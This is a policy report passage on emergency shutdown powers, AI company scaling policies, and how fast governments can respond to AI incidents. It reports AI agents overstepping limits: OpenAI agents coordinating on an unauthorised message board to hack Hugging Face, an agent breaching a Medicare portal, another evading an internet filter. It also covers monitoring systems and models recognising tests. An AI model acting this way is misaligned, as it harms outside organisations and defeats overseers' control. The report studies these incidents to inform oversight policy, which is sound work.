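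That condition covers both a developer that refuses to act and one that has lost control of its model. The state can force the first to act, but ordering the second to shut the model down achieves little. In that case, the state would need powers over other companies, such as those that own the data centres where copies of the model are running.

The proposals also include a power to cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. Under the plan described in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could limit the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The cap comes closer than the shutdown power to controlling what happens during development. Wiblin supports the plan and would go further, but he warns that companies could relabel their research to avoid the cap unless the law defines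 it well. He also notes that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, left the cap out of the list of measures he wanted.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, according to the sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes orders of increasing severity, from limiting access or disabling one ability to a complete shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no direct access to its servers.

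| | California's proposals | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | A listed incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
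| If the company objects | The order stands unless a court suspends it | The company has 48 hours to appeal, and the order stands meanwhile |
| Status in early December 2026 | Recommendations, with bills drafted | In a House committee since July |

The appeal rule comes from Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*.

California's trigger would allow officials to act on evidence of a coming disaster, whereas the federal one requires an incident to have happened. Some of the incidents listed in the federal bill, such as a model hiding its actions from its monitors, could occur before anyone is harmed. But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's models hacked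 the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have covered that breach. Legislators could close the gap by covering any incident that affects an outsider's computers, wherever it starts.

Neither power is close to taking effect. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends. Newsom asked California lawmakers to act within 30 days. But KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reports that the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority.

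CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom has announced an executive order that would let agencies start the administrative work before the bills pass. This is the kind of low-regret action a risk-agility plan needs, because it shortens the lead time without restricting any developer. The work could still be wasted if Congress overrides state law. The Senate draft would do that, as would the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI oversight, as introduced. One of the House bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state rules.

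### How much emergency power is too much?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use a shutdown law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects officials to misuse the law, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer.

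Thierer is probably right about fast attacks. A company that sees its own agent misbehaving can stop it in minutes, while a cabinet secretary has to be told, consult two colleagues and write an order. The secretary's power is more useful when the danger lasts for days and the company has a commercial reason to keep the system running. The power may also help even if it is never used, since a company that expects an order has a reason to act first.

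The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that an AI emergency might justify special powers but wants legislators to limit those powers in advance. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but these laws often cover any man-made event that threatens life or property. They can let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. During COVID-19, states tightened such laws only after governors had used them. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

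Cato would first require an objective trigger. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny, and a technical body with no ties to the company might have to confirm the facts. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would state which powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones.

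These limits partly support the case for a specific AI law. Without one, a governor facing an AI emergency would have to use emergency law written for disasters such as floods. The proposals in Sacramento and Washington already meet some of Cato's conditions, because they apply only to AI systems and call for measures proportionate to the danger. Their triggers are less objective because, although ten deaths can be counted, people can argue for months about whether a model pursued a goal that its developer never intended.

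Independent confirmation is the hardest condition to meet quickly. In the first hours of an incident, the company may have the only evidence, and Cato itself wants governors to remain free to act then. A law could allow a three-day order based on the company's own logs and require an independent finding for any longer order. That finding would come much faster if outside evaluators already worked inside the company, as California's proposals would require in some form.

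The 14-day limit also depends on the legislature being able to meet. California's legislature was due to be away for four weeks from 7 December. Under Cato's rule, an order issued on 8 December would lapse on 22 December, even if the danger were getting worse, unless somebody called the members back. Any law that sets such a limit should specify who can recall members and how soon they must vote.

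## Have plans of this kind been carried out when their triggers were met?

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan has not yet reached its most expensive decision, but triggers in other plans have already been met, including triggers in the safety policies of two leading AI companies.

### A flood, a pandemic and a hacking campaign

In July 2020, the United Nations released aid for a flood in Bangladesh before it arrived. Its emergency fund and aid agencies had agreed on two triggers for the Jamuna river. A ten-day forecast of severe flooding would start preparations, and a five-day forecast of water above a set level would release the money. The forecasts met the first trigger on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The fund released about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*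 (Pople, Hill, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. The money was not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The agencies had very little left to decide on 11 July, because they already had the money and a plan for delivering it. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since a poor family can use $53 even in a dry year.

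The World Health Organization (WHO) hesitated before declaring a swine flu pandemic in 2009. Phase 6, the highest on its pandemic scale, required sustained spread in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later, but did not declare phase 6 until 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. Several governments had urged it to consider how ill the virus made people, which the phases did not measure. Many national plans and vaccine contracts took effect at phase 6, whatever the severity. The pandemic was milder than planners had feared, the vaccine reached many countries only around the peak of the autumn wave, and several European governments ended up with millions of unused doses. The planned response did happen, but the trigger measured only part of what governments needed to know.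 In 2013 WHO separated its global phases from decisions about national action.

Under the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016, federal agencies form a joint group to coordinate the response to a "significant cyber incident". They did so in December 2020, within days of learning that hackers had entered government networks through SolarWinds software. The hackers had been spreading their malicious update since the spring, so the response started about nine months after the attack began.

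Officials were much slower to revise the plan. A 2014 law required regular updates but set no date, and the first draft revision appeared in December 2024, eight years after the original. By then, Congress had created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, so the plan was older than two of the main bodies that would carry it out. For AI incidents, Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises with companies and a standing procedure for learning from each incident, both of which would give officials chances to notice that a plan is out of date.

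None of these bodies had a competitor that would gain if the body followed its plan. An AI company that stops training a model may fall behind its rivals, so its safety policy is a harder test of whether such plans are carried out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its if-then commitments tied rising levels of dangerous capability to matching sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As GovAI describes it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, which was a little less direct and said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstripped its safety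 procedures.

Anthropic kept the first major commitment that came due. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which required filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights. It did so because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had not shown that the risk was high. Nine months later, Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's third version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

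Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to evade without something like the policy. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Many of them had other priorities, and a published commitment gave them a shared reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the result was worth so much of the company's effort.

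Anthropic also changed the policy's requirements as deadlines approached. Anthropic (2026) records that it narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The standard had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic to protect the weights from expert employees with authorised access in the time available. But a government that relied on the earlier standard would have received less protection than it expected.

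In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed smaller lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy described. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

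The requirements attached to the next thresholds would have been much harder to meet. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

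### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will promote the industry-wide measures but does not commit to following them if other companies do not.

It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a model that could double the pace of AI progress:

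- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

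Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when a pause would be hardest to keep. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation has arisen.

The new version also made the safeguards less specific. Anthropic had found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, so it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. It acknowledges that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

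Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because neither quick biology tests nor slow laboratory studies had settled whether its models were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might find the safeguards for later levels impossible to provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

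Karnofsky explains why Anthropic did not wait until a model crossed the next threshold. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that one would do so within two years. Protecting the weights from state-backed hackers by then would have required a pause, potentially of several years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look like crying wolf, because the evidence of danger would not yet have convinced anyone else.

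Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky responds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR's original proposal for such policies also let a company keep scaling if its competitors' conduct was dangerous enough, but required it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic never made that declaration, and it changed the policy before it had found that any model required a pause.

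By that account, Anthropic withdrew the planned response as the trigger approached. A government that had been counting on the pause would be no better off than if Anthropic had ignored the trigger. The episode also supports Anthropic's view that outside bodies should govern all the leading developers.

The new policy relies on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish risk reports every three to six months and grade its progress towards its published safety goals. If it justifies a decision largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. A revision in April let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

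Another revision in April clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it soon did so. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after a series of incidents, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

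### OpenAI's rule and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has had a comparable policy since December 2023. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it could continue developing a model only if the risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, attaches a halt to the "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

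- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders make the final decision. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that even for the lower "High" threshold, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

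The first test came from an event unrelated to the Critical threshold. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended.

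OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed some of this work under tighter controls, reviewing each kind separately. For two weeks, it also did no reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release.

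Astra, the model that would later cross the Critical threshold, had no part in the attack, and OpenAI had rated all its earlier models below Critical. The agents had therefore caused a serious incident without meeting the trigger for a halt. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools.

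OpenAI's new monitoring system has a trigger with a short lead time. Detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

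### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new security rules. It also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools.

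OpenAI halted only part of Astra's development. On 18 August, some training and testing met the new rules and could continue, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

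In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began a limited release on 3 September, initially giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

The written threshold influenced what OpenAI did in August. The company referred to its framework when it paused work on Astra, and it says the extra monitoring began with the finding of 7 August. It also acted on a suspicion, which is sensible when tests are unreliable. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have had 25 more days of development under weaker controls.

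It is much less clear that the threshold could have forced OpenAI to act against its wishes. When OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical, it had already decided that its safeguards were good enough. Its framework let the company make both judgments itself, and so decide whether a halt was due. A company in that position can avoid a full halt by finishing the safeguards before it declares the threshold met. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI delayed the declaration for this reason.

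OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards also came largely from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also built a trap based on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but models can often recognise tests, so it is weaker evidence about Astra's behaviour in ordinary use.

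OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### The pauses of late September

OpenAI soon paused again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

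A few days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Stopped some research activity and paused part of its training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
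| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | The Critical threshold, which Astra might have met |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest training run | Both the attack and the threshold |
| 1 to 3 September | Released Astra with limits on its hacking abilities | The Critical threshold, which Astra had met |
| Late September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents' unauthorised actions |
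| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results |

The broadest pauses followed incidents, while the written threshold led to narrower restrictions on one model. One reason may be that an incident is harder to dispute. Hugging Face knew of the break-in regardless of what OpenAI thought of its own test results. This gives governments another reason to use event triggers as well as capability thresholds.

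The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign that a test can stop a release before anyone is harmed. It is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous abilities. But the reports do not identify a rule that required the decision, and OpenAI may simply have judged the model unfit to sell.

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of this sort of policy. The events of 2026 don't prove him wrong. OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, but its summer pause in training lasted two weeks and followed an attack.

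### The Scenario Response Registry

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry, in which companies and government agencies would file dated plans for specified emergencies. This would make the plans visible and comparable before a crisis.

An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and agencies would then each file a plan in a standard format, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and the resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, test the plans against difficult scenarios and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios to add or change. The scenarios might be public, while the plans could stay confidential among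 the participants.

A hypothetical filing for an incident like the one in July might say that if an outside organisation reports an intrusion by the company's agents, the company will stop all similar runs within an hour and send its logs to the victim within a day. It would also name the team on call. Hugging Face could file its own plan, including whom it would contact. A reviewer could then notice, before an attack, if each expected the other to make the first call.

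Participants would have reasons to file good plans and keep to them. Those with better plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The authority would update each participant's score over time, and those with poor scores could face more audits or have to hold more capital.

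Mengesha gives several reasons why companies resist written triggers:

- The company pays for the delay or the standby staff, while the benefits are spread across society. Each company would prefer the others to pay.
- Vague plans are useful in negotiations with regulators and competitors. A written trigger reveals which trade-offs the managers are prepared to make and leaves them less freedom to change their minds.
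- It takes a lot of work to find good signposts and keep the data current. If a company sets its trigger badly, false alarms weaken support for the whole policy, while missed alarms allow harm to build up.

He also cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know exactly where the danger threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted everyone to cooperate. Anthropic similarly said that uncertainty about its thresholds had weakened its case for industry-wide action. A registry could make each company less uncertain about what the others would do, though it would not reveal where the danger begins.

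### Would a registry have changed these cases?

The Bangladesh flood plan already had most of what a registry would provide, including a dated trigger, a planned action and committed money. Before swine flu, reviewers could have asked what would happen if a mild virus reached phase 6, and might then have noticed how many governments had tied vaccine orders to a measure that ignored severity. Bonds could have made that problem worse by penalising governments that sensibly ordered fewer doses. A registry would have made it obvious that the US cyber plan was old, but it would not have detected the SolarWinds hackers any sooner.

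Anthropic might have benefited more. Its two remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, which it often cannot find out. If competitors had to file their plans, and an authority checked them, Anthropic would have better evidence about whether the conditions for a delay were met. Each company could also promise to pause if the others did, which would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

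However, a bond of the kind Mengesha describes would probably not have preserved the old promise. The company would lose the money if it failed to act once its trigger was met, but Anthropic changed its policy before the trigger was met. The registry would need a separate rule for companies that withdraw or weaken a plan.

In OpenAI's case, a good filing would have defined "halt further development" in advance. It could have specified which training must stop when a threshold might have been crossed, who would judge the safeguards and what evidence would allow work to resume. A filing would have been less useful in the attack on Hugging Face. The scenario panel might have foreseen agents escaping from a test, but no filing could have helped OpenAI respond until it knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI would also have needed better monitoring.

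The size of the bond matters too. Suppose that a company cares only about money. It will act when:

cost of acting < chance of losing the bond × size of the bond

In an invented example, a pause would cost $300 million and the company thinks it has a 60% chance of losing its bond if it carries on. The bond then has to exceed $500 million to make pausing cheaper. If the company itself decides whether the trigger has been met, that chance might be only 10%, and the bond would have to exceed $3 billion. A larger bond would also give the company a stronger reason to find that its model is just below the threshold, so an outside body should make the decision.

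Large bonds would also lead companies to try to file triggers that are unlikely ever to be met. The authority would therefore have to set minimum triggers for the most dangerous scenarios, making it act much like a regulator.

Mengesha recognises that participants might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that governments might mistake a full registry for real preparation. The companies might also gain too much influence over the choice of scenarios. He argues that a modest version is still worth starting soon, because it would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It could improve coordination, but it would have little power to make a company keep an expensive promise.

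### Promises that the law can enforce

Legislators can also make companies' existing policies enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its safety practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a long pause. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

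A notice period would make it harder for companies to escape a commitment by changing it. Suppose a law let companies strengthen their commitments immediately but required a year's notice before they weakened one. If Anthropic had given notice on 24 February 2026, its old promise to pause would have stayed in force until February 2027. Competitors and governments would have had that year to respond, perhaps by agreeing on a common rule.

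Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old commitments were distorting its safety work every day, and a notice period would have prolonged the problem. To address this objection, an independent regulator could be allowed to waive the notice if a company showed that the old rule was making people less safe. It should not do so merely because the trigger was about to be met.

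## Can governments respond as fast as AI changes?

A year's notice that a company is weakening its commitments would help only a government that can act within a year. That depends on how long four steps take: detecting that the risk has changed, reporting it to people with authority, deciding what to do, and waiting for the decision to take effect. Lead time, as this report has used the term so far, covers only the last step.

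### 88 days to switch off a website

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

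The case is useful because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
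| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect its agent's breach of a Medicare portal. It found the breach only because it was searching billions of old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and the government's own systems had not detected it. OpenAI then took another 29 days to report it. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny. It now says it should have shared its preliminary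 findings sooner.

The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw and shut the portal.

The government could not have known anything until 83 of the 88 days had passed, so quicker ministers would have made little difference. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's, counted from 12 August, could have saved 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

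News also travelled slowly inside the government. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact and planned to tell the minister's office at a regular meeting. It had not told the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when somebody in the minister's office asked whether it had. The rating fairly described the damage but didn't reflect what the breach revealed about AI agents. A risk-agility plan could prevent this with an event trigger that requires any unauthorised access by an AI agent to be reported straight to the person in charge of the plan, however little harm it does.

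Services Australia could act quickly once it had confirmed the flaw, because it owned the portal and didn't need a new law to switch it off. Changing the rules for AI developers takes longer. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach.

Detection can be slow even when investigators know what they are looking for. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, 85 days after it began. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so a government relying on the public report would have had to take much of it on trust.

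### How long a law or a rule takes

For decisions and their effects, Egan and colleagues give several figures from the United States.

| Measure | Time taken | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cybersecurity order, 2024 | 2 days | Disconnecting a faulty product from federal civilian agencies' computers |
| CARES Act, the pandemic aid law of 2020 | Slightly over a week | Start of negotiations to the president's signature |
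| AI Action Plan, 2025 | 180 days | Executive order to published plan |
| CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories | Over a year | Passage through Congress |
| Ordinary federal rule | 2 to 3 years | Proposal to final implementation |

The delays can add up. If Congress took a year to pass an AI law and an agency then took two years to write the rules under it, developers would have no new requirements to follow for three years.

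The CARES Act is the best evidence that a legislature can move quickly on something large, but it is weak evidence that Congress would act as fast on a worrying AI test result. Congress passed the act when the pandemic was already under way, and much of it distributed money, which is easier to agree on in a week than a technical standard for testing AI models.

Agencies can also act faster by shortening or skipping public comment on a rule for "good cause", and some issue the rule first and invite comments afterwards. Egan and colleagues note that critics accuse agencies of overusing this route to push through controversial rules. A rule on AI would probably be controversial, so a plan should not assume that a court will uphold the use of this route if it is challenged.

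### What happens to AI in the meantime

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how fast AI agents are improving. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Poleg, who charts METR's data up to April 2026, gives about 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) uses a round figure of four months.

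All these figures are uncertain. The 89-day figure came from a revised set of tasks, and the old set had given 109 days. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Estimates for single models are even less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artifact.

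Others doubt that the measure means much outside the test. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that computers score the tasks automatically, that mistakes in them rarely have lasting consequences, and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks are all software tasks and that succeeding half the time is a low standard.

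Four months is therefore a reasonable working value, as long as planners also try 89 days and seven months to see how much their answer changes.

If L is the total delay and D is the doubling time, both in the same units, then:

growth during the delay = 2^(L ÷ D)

For example, if the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 during a one-year delay. Egan and colleagues report that the horizon nearly tripled during the 180 days it took to produce the AI Action Plan, and the formula gives a factor of 2.8 with the same doubling time. This agreement tests the arithmetic more than the trend, because their figure probably also rests on METR's data.

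In the invented novice test, scores rose by a fixed number of points each month, so officials found the trigger by subtracting. A horizon multiplies, so they have to divide:

highest workable trigger = dangerous horizon ÷ 2^(L ÷ D)

Suppose that danger began at a horizon of 40 hours. That number is only illustrative, because a horizon on software tasks is a rough guide to danger. Each cell shows how much the horizon would grow during the delay and the highest trigger that could still work.

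| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times; 22 hours | 2.8 times; 14 hours | 4.1 times; 10 hours |
| One year | 3.3 times; 12 hours | 8 times; 5 hours | 17 times; 2.3 hours |
| Two years | 11 times; 3.7 hours | 64 times; 38 minutes | 295 times; 8 minutes |

We can compare these triggers with real models using the estimates Lee gives. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes of programming. A government that needed two years would have had to start when o1 came out. A government that needed one year could have waited for GPT-5.2, which reached about six hours a year later. It would be hard enough to persuade a legislature that a six-hour horizon foreshadows a danger at 40 hours, and a 40-minute horizon would probably convince almost nobody.

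A small error in the estimated doubling time can also make the response late. Suppose officials want the response in place by the time the horizon reaches 40 hours. They assume the horizon doubles every four months and allow a year for the response, so they set the trigger at 5 hours. If the true doubling time is 89 days, the horizon reaches 40 hours after 267 days, more than three months before the response is ready.

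### When a late response cannot undo the damage

A late rule can still help if the developer controls the model, because the developer can withdraw it or add safeguards. Once the developer has released the weights, it can no longer do either.

Suppose that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the government has about 122 days before anyone can download something similar. If the government takes 83 days to learn of the ability, as Australia did with the Medicare breach, about 39 days remain. Congress could pass a law in that time if it moved as fast as it did on the CARES Act, but an agency could not complete an ordinary rule. Officials also could not wait for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025, whose results took nearly eight months to appear.

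The lag also gives governments time to prepare, because closed models show early what open ones will soon be able to do. A government could use a test result from a closed model to trigger rules on open releases. It would still have little control over an open model from another country, so the same result should also trigger defensive measures that work wherever the model comes from, such as fixing software flaws or expanding disease detection.

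### The case that there is too little time

Leong's caveat that a plan may come too late has become more pressing since METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that number very uncertain.

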